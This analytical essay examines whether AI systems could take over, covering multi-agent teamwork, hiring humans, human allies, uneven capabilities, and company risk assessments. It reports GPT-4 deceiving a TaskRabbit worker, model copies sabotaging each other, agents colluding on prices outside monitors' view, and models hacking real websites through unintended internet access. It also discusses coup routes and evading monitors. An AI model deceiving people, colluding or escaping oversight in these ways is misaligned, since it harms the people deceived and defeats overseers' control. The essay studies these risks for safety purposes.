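In October the company Axiom released a similar proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof spanned about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and show the blueprint the agents started from.

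Agents may need less direction in future. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours with an ordinary shared database and no researcher steering them. But the agents began with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier proof, so the problem was already largely divided up.

Programming suits such teams too. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. The project cost about $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux operating system. In all these projects a computer could check the result, so the AI did not have to judge it.

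Copies add labour but no new skills, and they tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives two examples. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents sharing a limited system each kept asking it to accept their own jobs. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

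Copies are more useful when they have different information or search different places. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 programs. They found 266, while agents working separately found 21. Much of that difference came from using four times as much computation and searching more of the code. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same amount of computation per flaw. But both searches found only 12 of the same flaws, so even copies of one model can find different things. They might still all miss a kind of flaw that the model does not recognise.

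### Work that no computer can score

The same Anthropic researchers asked teams of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. The games were bad, with confusing controls and no gentle introduction to them. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Some of the newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Anthropic blamed the poor games on the models' taste, which a larger team of the same models would share.

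Teams can even fail to use facts that a single agent would have used. In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right.

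Other researchers have found that teamwork can help or hurt. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* reports on 180 experiments in which using a team improved results by as much as 81 per cent or worsened them by as much as 70 per cent, depending on the task. In *CooperBench*, a test of programming agents, success fell by 30 per cent on average when agents worked together. The agents sent vague messages, broke commitments and misjudged what their partners were planning.

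Research falls between these extremes, because a computer can check a result but not whether the question was worth asking. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a 12-week experiment in which 936 agents, run by 35 human laboratories, wrote and reviewed studies. The agents reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but had few new ideas.

The AI Village is the closest of these projects to ordinary life. In 2025 its agents raised about $2,000 for charity and drew about two dozen people to a San Francisco park for a story they had written. A human volunteer hosted the event. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) reports that by 2026 the project had grown from four agents to 27, running for eight hours a day. Kozobarich compares it to a field site rather than a controlled experiment. It can show that agents are able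 to do something, but it is much less useful for estimating how often they would succeed.

### Other AIs as partners

A different company's model might notice a mistake that every copy of the first AI would miss. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes agents from several model families that chose their own research directions, worked without a coordinator, and found new results on five mathematical problems. But those agents all had the same research goal, and an AI planning a takeover could not assume that another company's model would share its aim.

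Even copies of the same AI can work against each other if they have different instructions. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and none knew about the others. They concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began sabotaging each other's work. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of 120 runs, sometimes after locking the others out. Most runs with two older models ended by force or without a settlement.

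A milder problem can arise when agents serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) tested agents on simulated tasks such as ordering food for a group or sharing a budget. In all four environments, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. A leader and clear priorities helped when agents shared a budget. An AI trying to coordinate agents that worked for thousands of users would have a much harder version of this problem, since none of those users would have approved its goal.

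However, AIs can cooperate quickly when it benefits them. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a simulated market and told each to maximise its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. They still matched each other's prices to the penny without one, by watching a public list. Because similar models tend to reason alike, they might coordinate without sending any messages that a monitor could read.

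TakeoverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* describes deployed AIs in different roles doing this on a much larger scale. Such a group would count as a single AI only if it could settle disagreements and act on one plan after taking over.

### Hiring people

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, researchers at the Alignment Research Center tested whether it could acquire resources and avoid shutdown. At one point it needed to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

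GPT-4 met nearly every condition for this tiny task. It knew what it could not do, the job took one sentence to describe, the website would show whether the answer was right, and GPT-4 lied to allay the worker's suspicion. However, a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the site for it. The test showed that a model could deceive a stranger in a short exchange, but it provided very little evidence about whether a model could run a workforce.

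Hiring has since become much easier. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise physical errands and pay people to do them. A Wired reporter who signed up found that many of the jobs were publicity for AI companies. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's Dots, which are personal agents, can work in a space shared with a user's colleagues and can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. The user still owns these accounts and can look at them.

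Some people also act on an agent's suggestion without being paid. 虎嗅网's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a temporary community in California where 239 residents each had an agent for four weeks. The agents compared their owners' needs and proposed 572 meetings, and both people accepted in 147 cases. One resident introduced himself by saying that his agent had told him to come over. But meeting a neighbour is a small favour, and some agents had made up details in their introductions.

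Managing people is harder than finding them. AI systems already direct paid staff in Andon Labs' shops and cafés, and the systems have made expensive mistakes. Toner expects AI to be able to build a relationship with one person by text long before it can manage a video call full of people with conflicting goals. An AI could hire a human manager, but it would then have to judge whether the manager was any good.

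### Allies in high office

A general or president allied with an AI could use their authority on its behalf, and might have good reasons of their own to do so. People who only run errands for the AI could not give it that kind of authority.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described this kind of partnership from the human side in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have normally needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the state running. Any of them can refuse. If AI systems did most of this work, a few leaders could seize power with far less human help.

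Davidson and colleagues identified three main dangers. A leader might replace people with AIs that are openly loyal to the leader. Someone inside an AI company might give its systems a secret loyalty, which would then spread through every institution that used them. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is very good at planning, weapons development or hacking.

A president and an AI could each supply abilities the other lacks. The president has legal authority, command of armed people and a lifetime's knowledge of colleagues, while the AI has an enormous supply of expert labour that does not resign in protest. The AI might not need to be good at strategy if the president was. But a person can read only a tiny part of what thousands of AI agents produce, so the president would have to leave more and more decisions to the AI as the operation grew.

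Whether this would be a takeover by a single AI depends on whether the AI or the president would win if they disagreed. If the AI could replace the president and keep control, it would have the decisive strategic advantage, whatever the president believed. The takeover would instead be a human coup carried out with AI if the president could switch the AI off and stay in power. For a time, they might need each other.

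The partner who seems stronger at first can lose. In January 1933 Franz von Papen helped make Adolf Hitler chancellor of Germany, confident that he and other conservatives would control him. Papen had the president's trust, and conservatives held most of the cabinet posts. In June 1934 Hitler's men murdered two of Papen's close associates, and Papen soon left the government. A human ally could make the same mistake about an AI, or an AI about a human, who might have it retrained as soon as the coup succeeded.

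### Witnesses and advisers

Any helper an AI uses could expose it. A software tool wouldn't decide to report the AI, but a hired courier might call the police, and another company's AI might alert its own developer. An AI with fewer skills would need more helpers, so it would run a greater risk of exposure.

Most helpers would not need to know much about the plan, though. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and most learned that they had been enriching uranium for a bomb only when the United States announced that it had used one. Much of the work an AI needed would seem just as innocent to the people doing it. For example, an accountant who files a company's taxes has no reason to suspect that its owner is a front for an AI.

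Oak Ridge had advantages that an AI would lack. The workers knew that their own government was paying them, and they expected secrecy in wartime. Even so, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the wider project and knew about the bomb, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union because he believed in communism. Investigators can also later connect tasks that looked harmless separately.

Keeping helpers ignorant makes them less useful too. While scientists at Los Alamos were designing the atomic bomb, Richard Feynman supervised technicians who ran calculations without knowing what they were for. He recalled that they solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them the purpose, they invented better methods and solved nine in three months. A helper who sees only one piece of a plan also can't warn the AI if the whole plan is foolish.

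An AI that lacks judgment would have serious trouble making up for it with advisers, because choosing them takes judgment. Niccolò Machiavelli argued in *The Prince* that an unwise ruler cannot be well advised unless he happens to hand everything to one very able man, who will soon take the state from him. An AI would likewise risk either getting bad advice or losing control to its adviser. Suppose 30 per cent of possible advisers are good, and the AI can tell good from bad 60 per cent of the time. An adviser it approves has only a 39 per cent chance of being good. If the AI were right 80 per cent of the time, that chance would rise to 63 per cent.

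An AI could instead choose advisers by their forecasting records, which takes less judgment. It could ask 50 people to forecast ordinary political events for a year and keep those who did best. This might work well for elections and cabinet reshuffles, but it would be much less useful for predicting whether a particular general would join a coup, because hardly anyone has a record of predicting that. An adviser who knew the general well enough to answer would also probably guess why the AI was asking.

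## Does uneven ability undermine the idea of a single capability threshold?

An AI could be the best programmer in the world and still be unable to tell which general would join a coup. Such an AI is hard to place on a single scale of capability, yet many forecasts use one. Toner singles out a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner that labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high-school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. If ability rose along one line, an AI would become able to take over at some point on it, and people could try to estimate how far off that point was.

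Real models are often much better than people at one task and worse at another. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, models could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't reliably tell the time. The word "jagged" for this unevenness goes back to a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants. As *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recounts, AI improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

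### How jagged are AI models?

People are uneven too, so jaggedness means unevenness relative to the human pattern. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure it. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. A result of +1 means that the model is one standard deviation better than the average person. They cap these results, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score can't swamp the others. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped scores:

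*J* = √[(1/*N*) × Σ(*z*<sub>*i*</sub> − *m*)²],

where *N* is the number of tasks, *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is the capped score on task *i*, and *m* is the average of those scores. A model that was two standard deviations better than people at everything would have an index of 0, and so would one that was two standard deviations worse at everything.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tests, a mathematics contest (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1):

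| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The index fell because the newer model improved much more at the puzzles than at mathematics. But two tasks are weak evidence, and the example is only meant to illustrate the method. With two scores, the index is half the gap between them, so a different pair of tests might have shown Gemini becoming more jagged. The tests also limit how high a model can score, to 2.5 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and about 1.6 above it on the puzzles. A model that got everything right would therefore have an index of about 0.47, however uneven it was on harder problems.

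The cap is a bigger drawback for anyone worried about a takeover. An AI that hacked far better than any human would score 3, the same as one that matched the best person in about 740. The index also doesn't show which abilities are low, so a model that was strong at music and weak at strategy could have the same index as one with those scores reversed.

A profile of an AI's separate abilities is more informative than a single score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that thinks with at least the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard theory of intelligence to divide human mental abilities into ten groups, each worth 10 points. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 4 for vision and 0 for storing long-term memories. Its total was 57, compared with 27 for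 GPT-4.

In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Google and OpenAI, some of them small, on more than 19,000 questions. The models were generally strongest at factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest at planning and at reasoning about objects and actions. An AI with these strengths and weaknesses might understand what a general wanted but be unable to organise a coup. Its social understanding might also be shallower than it looked, because a model can sometimes pass written tests of this ability by recognising a familiar type of puzzle.

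### Will the gaps last?

Some gaps have closed quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that leading models scored under 5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, when it came out in 2025. People had succeeded in 62 per cent of their attempts, and GPT-5.5 scored 85 per cent in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models went from struggling at the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty in six months. Yet models failed to automate a sample of Epoch AI's work, which included designing graphics and drafting short articles.

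Toner gives four reasons why other gaps might last. One is that developers can train a model intensively only if they can score its work, and a business strategy, or even a plan for a child's summer camps, is much harder to score than a computer program. Another is that a model needs the relevant information in a form it can read. A program is already text, but much of what people know about their own institutions is not written down.

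The other two reasons are adversaries and physical work. An enemy army would work hard to make an AI fail, unlike a scientist who uses it and wants it to succeed. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds parts for his experiments, finds that they don't quite work, and tries again. She doubts that an AI without such experience could advise him as well as a senior scientist could over a video call. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks.

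All four reasons apply to a takeover. Nobody can reliably score a plan for a coup before it is tried, much political knowledge is unwritten, other people would be trying to stop the AI, and someone or something has to keep the power stations running. So the abilities that improve most slowly could be ones the AI would badly need.

The main counterargument is that AI will fix its own weaknesses. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) expects AI to automate AI research from end to end. An automated researcher could then treat poor judgment as one more research problem. Morris and colleagues expect AI's abilities to remain uneven, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to teach itself whatever it lacked.

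Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that nobody becomes good at most things without practice, and that an AI shut inside a data centre would have nothing to practise on. The internet is full of advice about negotiating but has few records that a model could use to practise it. Learning more from each example wouldn't help if there were no examples. Simulations might not help either, because the AI couldn't check whether its simulated voters behaved like real ones. It could keep improving on its own tests without getting better at winning elections. Reed compares this to preparing for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. Reed spends weeks planning a strategy for each game, and the plan bears little resemblance to what happens after the first five minutes.

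Reed's argument is convincing for an isolated AI, but less so for AI companies as they now operate, because their customers include people who negotiate and manage for a living, and the companies can learn from some of that use. Reed in fact expects wide use of this kind to lead eventually to superintelligence.

AI systems' abilities are also uneven within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that speed up the company's research but perform unevenly. Udinmwen reports that they handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs but did much worse at complex coding.

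In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. That technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of its improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These are early results based on one technique, so models might do better at other kinds of research. But the results suggest that the models of October 2026 would have struggled to fix their own weaknesses without human help.

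### Does the average, the weakest or the strongest ability count?

Even lasting gaps in an AI's abilities might not matter if its strengths could make up for them. Its chances of taking over might depend on its average ability, on its weakest ability among those a takeover requires, or on its strongest ability, if it could use that one to acquire the rest.

A single formula covers all three possibilities. If an AI's abilities have scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, their generalised mean is

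*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = [(*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*]<sup>1/*p*</sup>.

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lowering *p* gives more weight to low scores, and raising it gives more weight to high scores. At the extremes, only the lowest or highest score matters.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied the formula to GPT-5's ten scores. The ordinary average was 58 per cent, the geometric mean (the limit as *p* approaches 0) was 16 per cent, and the result at *p* = −1 was practically zero. The 16 per cent figure is partly arbitrary because it depends on the number Fourati substituted for GPT-5's zero in memory storage, which would otherwise have made the geometric mean zero. Fourati used one-millionth, and using one-thousandth would have roughly doubled the result.

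Still, the calculation shows how much one gap can matter. Fourati also imagined a model that scored 30 per cent for memory storage and matched GPT-5 on everything else. Its ordinary average would be only 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for GPT-5.

The average is a reasonable guide when one ability can substitute for another. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutions "capability contortions". For example, developers make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by letting it read a very large amount of text at once. This can work for a large computer program but not for weeks of accumulated experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model with a total score of 90 per cent and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Its skill at mathematics would not make up for forgetting which officials it had lied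 to.

A weakest-link task fails if any required ability is too low, so the weakest ability matters most. Economists describe such work with an "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. But people can often change the task. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey expects businesses to create new sequences of steps that AI can do well at every stage. An AI could likewise choose a route to power that avoided its weaknesses, such as staying inside the company that built it instead of leading a coup. It would have less freedom than a business, though, because its opponents could try to force it into situations it handled badly.

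An AI's strongest ability is the one that matters if the AI can use it to develop the others in time, as Bostrom's argument about intelligence amplification assumes. Tools, people and other AIs could also make up for some of its weaknesses.

### When one ability lags behind

Suppose a takeover requires coding, persuasion and strategy, each at level 10 or higher. An AI's coding starts at 9 and gains 3 points a year. Its persuasion starts at 8 and its strategy at 4, and each gains 1 point a year.

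| Year | Coding | Persuasion | Strategy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 21 | 12 | 8 | 13.7 |
| 6 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 17 |

The average passes 10 in under two years, when strategy is still below 6. If every ability has to reach 10, the AI is not ready until year six, when its coding is at 27.

Conversion could bring the date forward. Suppose that once coding reached 20, the AI could use it to improve its strategy by 3 points a year instead of 1. Coding would reach 20 after about three years and eight months. Strategy would reach 10 about nine months later, roughly a year and a half sooner than without conversion.

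These numbers are invented, and real abilities have no common scale, so a coding score of 27 doesn't mean three times as much ability as a score of 9. But the example shows why a gap can be both reassuring and dangerous.

Uneven ability is reassuring because it delays the takeover by more than four years after the average passes 10, and people might notice the danger in that time. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged AI may be a specialist that still needs people's help with complex plans. It would then "arguably" be less likely to escape human control than a smoother AI, although they call for research to test this. A specialist might also attempt something ambitious and get caught while people could still stop it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in, but they left behind weeks of messages that investigators could read.

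This warning would be useful only if developers were testing for the ability the AI still lacked. They might track coding and persuasion closely but overlook that one. Morris and colleagues recommend tracking a model's weakest abilities as well as its strongest, because improvement in the weakest may mean that the model is becoming able to combine its skills. A specialist AI could still cause great harm in the meantime, by accident or by helping a human criminal.

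The gap is dangerous because the other abilities keep growing while strategy catches up. If all three had reached 10 together, the AI would have been barely good enough at each, and defenders might have had a fair chance of stopping it. In year six, they instead face an AI that is barely good enough at strategy but has reached 27 in coding, far above the 10 it needed. Defences that would have held against an AI with a coding level of 10 may fail against this one.

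Danger can therefore arrive suddenly even if every ability improves gradually. Strategy gains one point in year six, as it did in each of the previous five years, but this point brings the last ability up to the bar. Some people who expect a sudden transition also think that the dangerous abilities will arrive close together, because they all depend on general intelligence. If so, the earlier abilities would have less time to grow far beyond the bar, but people would also have less warning.

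The likely winner of a contest can also change while one side's skill grows steadily. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A program rated 250 points below a grandmaster should score about 0.19 per game on average, and one rated 250 points above should score about 0.81. Chess programs have gained roughly 50 rating points a year for decades, and at that rate a program would gain those 500 points in ten years. That is not sudden, but a skill that improved four times as fast would make the same gain in two and a half years.

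### Do abilities arrive in surges?

The worked example assumes that each ability improves at a constant rate, but developers often concentrate on whatever is holding their models back. Ethan Mollick, who helped coin the term "jagged frontier", discusses such bottlenecks in *The Shape of AI*, published on One Useful Thing. In one study, GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 large medical reviews in two days, a task that would have taken about 12 years of human work. But it couldn't email other researchers to ask for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases.

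The historian Thomas Hughes noticed that a single unsolved problem, which he called a "reverse salient", often held up the development of electrical systems. Mollick expects AI to improve suddenly whenever a company solves such a problem. For example, AI models could summarise a book well for more than a year before they could turn the summary into attractive slides, because they had to draw the slides by writing code. Once Google's image generator was good enough, Google's models could make the slides as pictures. If poor strategy became the main obstacle to selling AI managers, companies might put enormous effort into improving it, and strategy might improve much faster than one point a year.

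Not every bottleneck is a lack of ability. As Mollick points out, a company that discovers drugs ten times as fast still has to find patients for clinical trials and wait for the results. Similarly, an AI that had solved every intellectual problem in a takeover might still have to wait for an election, or for someone to finish building a factory.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for surges in AI ability at ordinary work. They had 41 models attempt examples of more than 6,000 largely text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. Workers with relevant experience then judged whether a manager would accept the results without changes.

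MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) concludes that surges in ability are "the exception, not the rule". If abilities arrived in surges, success would fall steeply as tasks got longer, and a slightly better model would suddenly master tasks the previous one had failed. But making a task ten times as long lowered a 60 per cent success rate by only about 7 percentage points. The slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data, mostly on software tasks, implies a much steeper drop of about 26 points. Newer models also improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, leading models' success on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60 per cent to just over 70.

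This is good evidence that AI won't suddenly master most written work, but weaker evidence about a takeover. Each task came with all the information the model needed, and nobody was trying to make the model fail. The study also left out purely physical work and long exchanges with other people. It therefore excluded most of the difficulties that Toner expects to keep AI's abilities uneven.

Steady progress on separate tasks can also produce a surge in an AI's ability to carry out plans that combine many of them. Mertens and colleagues project that AI success rates on most of the tasks they studied will reach 88 to 97 per cent by 2030 if recent trends continue. If a plan has ten independent parts that must all succeed, an AI that succeeds at each part 60 per cent of the time will complete the plan only 0.6 per cent of the time. An AI that succeeds at each part 97 per cent of the time will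 complete it 74 per cent of the time, over 100 times as often.

### A boundary instead of a level

There can still be a threshold for takeover, but one number can't describe it. If only two abilities mattered, you could draw a chart with one on each axis and shade every combination that would let an AI take over. The threshold is the edge of the shaded region. It slopes where more of one ability can make up for less of the other, and has a square corner where neither can replace the other. Each additional ability would add another axis to the chart.

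Two AIs with the same average can therefore be on opposite sides of the boundary. Suppose a second developer improves coding, persuasion and strategy evenly. Its AI crosses the boundary when all three reach 10. The AI in the earlier example has an average of 16 after about five years and five months, but it still can't take over because its strategy is only 9.4.

A single scale can still be useful for comparing AIs that develop in similar ways. Prunty and colleagues found that their six models had very similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses, so a higher average might well mean that a model was closer to the boundary. But the comparison could fail if even one company trained its models differently. In that study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was far ahead of the other five models at planning but differed much less from them in knowledge and language.

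There is also more than one capability threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can create a pandemic, AI that can attack critical infrastructure, and AI that can keep itself running indefinitely. An AI that could create a pandemic would have what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage, even if it was worse than a well-educated adult at many other things and had no prospect of taking over the world.

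The boundary moves as the world changes. Suppose defenders get better at spotting an AI's plans, so that the strategy score it needs rises from 10 by half a point a year. The AI in the example would then reach the required score after 12 years instead of six. If the required score rose by a full point a year, the AI would never reach it. Automating power stations and factories could instead lower the required score.

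## How do developers and evaluators judge whether current models could do it?

Nobody knows exactly which combinations of abilities would let an AI take over, but AI companies still have to decide whether each new model is safe to use. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a company could make for a model's safety into four kinds. The company could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that people could stop it if it tried, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe.

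### The argument from inability

A model cannot cause a harm if it lacks an ability that the harm requires, whatever its goals. This argument is attractive because a model's goals are hard to observe. If evaluators could show that a model couldn't carry out any plan lasting more than a day, they wouldn't need to know whether its goals included gaining power.

The argument holds only if:

- every route to the harm requires the missing ability;
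- the model really lacks the ability, and has not merely failed to display it;
- tools, people and other AIs could not supply it;
- the model will go on lacking it for as long as the company uses the model.

The most useful abilities to test are those that many routes to takeover require, because weakness in one of them would rule out all of those routes. Evaluators then don't have to show that a model is weak at everything. Suppose an AI could take over either by leading a coup, which requires persuasion and concealment, or by subverting its developer, which requires hacking and concealment. Poor concealment would rule out both routes, while poor persuasion would rule out only the coup. But there may be a route nobody has thought of that doesn't require concealment.

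Showing that a model lacks an ability is also harder than showing that it has one, because a single success proves the model can do something, while a failure might be bad luck. A model that succeeded 3 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of failing 100 independent attempts in a row. A company that runs a model millions of times might worry about success rates far below 3 per cent, although a model that usually failed would probably get caught.

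### Separate thresholds for separate abilities

Most company safety frameworks set a threshold for each dangerous ability and call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has separate thresholds for automating AI research and for helping to develop new biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but dropped persuasion, which it had tracked before. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The two companies thus disagreed about whether to set a threshold for this ability, which is on all four lists compared earlier.

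Setting a separate threshold for each ability is practical because different dangers need different safeguards. Blocking questions about pathogens, for example, doesn't stop an AI from tampering with its developer's research. But a company that uses separate thresholds can overlook a dangerous combination of abilities. Suppose it sets the threshold at 10 for hacking and for persuasion. A model that scores 9 on both reaches neither threshold, even if it could steal an official's messages and use them to win that official's trust. Meanwhile, a model that scores 15 for hacking and 2 for persuasion reaches one threshold but may be much further from being able to take over. Lowering both thresholds would catch the first model but would also cause more false alarms.

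*Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, describes another threat model that the policy has included. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. No single ability has to be extreme, so the model is closer to a capability profile, and it includes the AI's position as well as its skills. However, it is harder to turn into a test with a clear pass mark.

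A company can also change its thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August report redefined both of Anthropic's thresholds. The new one for biological weapons covers only whether an AI could substitute for scarce human experts. Mowshowitz thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring all others. He also expects companies to rewrite any threshold that a model crosses in a seemingly harmless way, and would rather they kept their promises.

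Crossing a threshold may not force a company to stop. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

### From benchmarks to scenarios

TakeOverBench is a public website meant to connect benchmark scores to takeover scenarios. It tracks progress on eight of the nine dangerous capabilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues, leaving out deception, and links them to four scenarios. A takeover using weapons of mass destruction draws on seven of them, and one using persuasion draws on six. Collusion among AIs in powerful positions draws on long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy. Self-improvement draws only on AI development.

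This is more useful than a single score because it shows which abilities each scenario depends on. A model that scored high on six of the seven abilities in the weapons scenario might still be unable to carry it out if it scored very low on the seventh. The self-improvement scenario, however, depends on the assumption that skill at AI research could produce all the other abilities, which is the most disputed part of Bostrom's argument.

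TakeOverBench warns that some benchmark scores may not perfectly reflect the underlying ability, and that experts may disagree about how likely the scenarios are. Rising scores also can't show whether one model could combine the abilities in a single plan. The eight abilities do not include surviving without human maintainers, which the weapons scenario might require.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

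Companies can also assess the overall danger from a particular model. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April it judged the risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be still very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

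The August assessment covers models that existed on 15 July, including one called Model 2 that Anthropic was using internally and did not plan to release. It describes eight ways a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe, including undermining safety research, corrupting the training of future models, escaping from the company, and influencing decisions in major governments. Most of these are possible early steps towards a takeover, so an AI might manage one of them and still be far from able to take over the world.

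Anthropic's case relies heavily on its models' limited abilities. The first of its eight main claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, the evidence comes from tests in which models were poor at reasoning without revealing it and at hiding their actions. Anthropic also argues that severe misalignment across a broad range of situations would probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

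These arguments could fail together. Mowshowitz says Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. A model that could hide its intentions might both pass behavioural tests and evade the safeguards. Suppose three lines of defence each have a 10 per cent chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the model has a hidden ability that defeats all three, that chance rises to about 5 per cent.

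According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic considered the risk very low based on its claims alone, but chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. He agrees that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now. But he doubts that ruling out eight listed dangers rules out the rest, and he is less confident than Anthropic that the company would notice a problem. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

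### METR's October 2026 review

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

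METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR was judging Anthropic's evidence rather than investigating the models itself. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's write-up but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change while Anthropic reviewed it.

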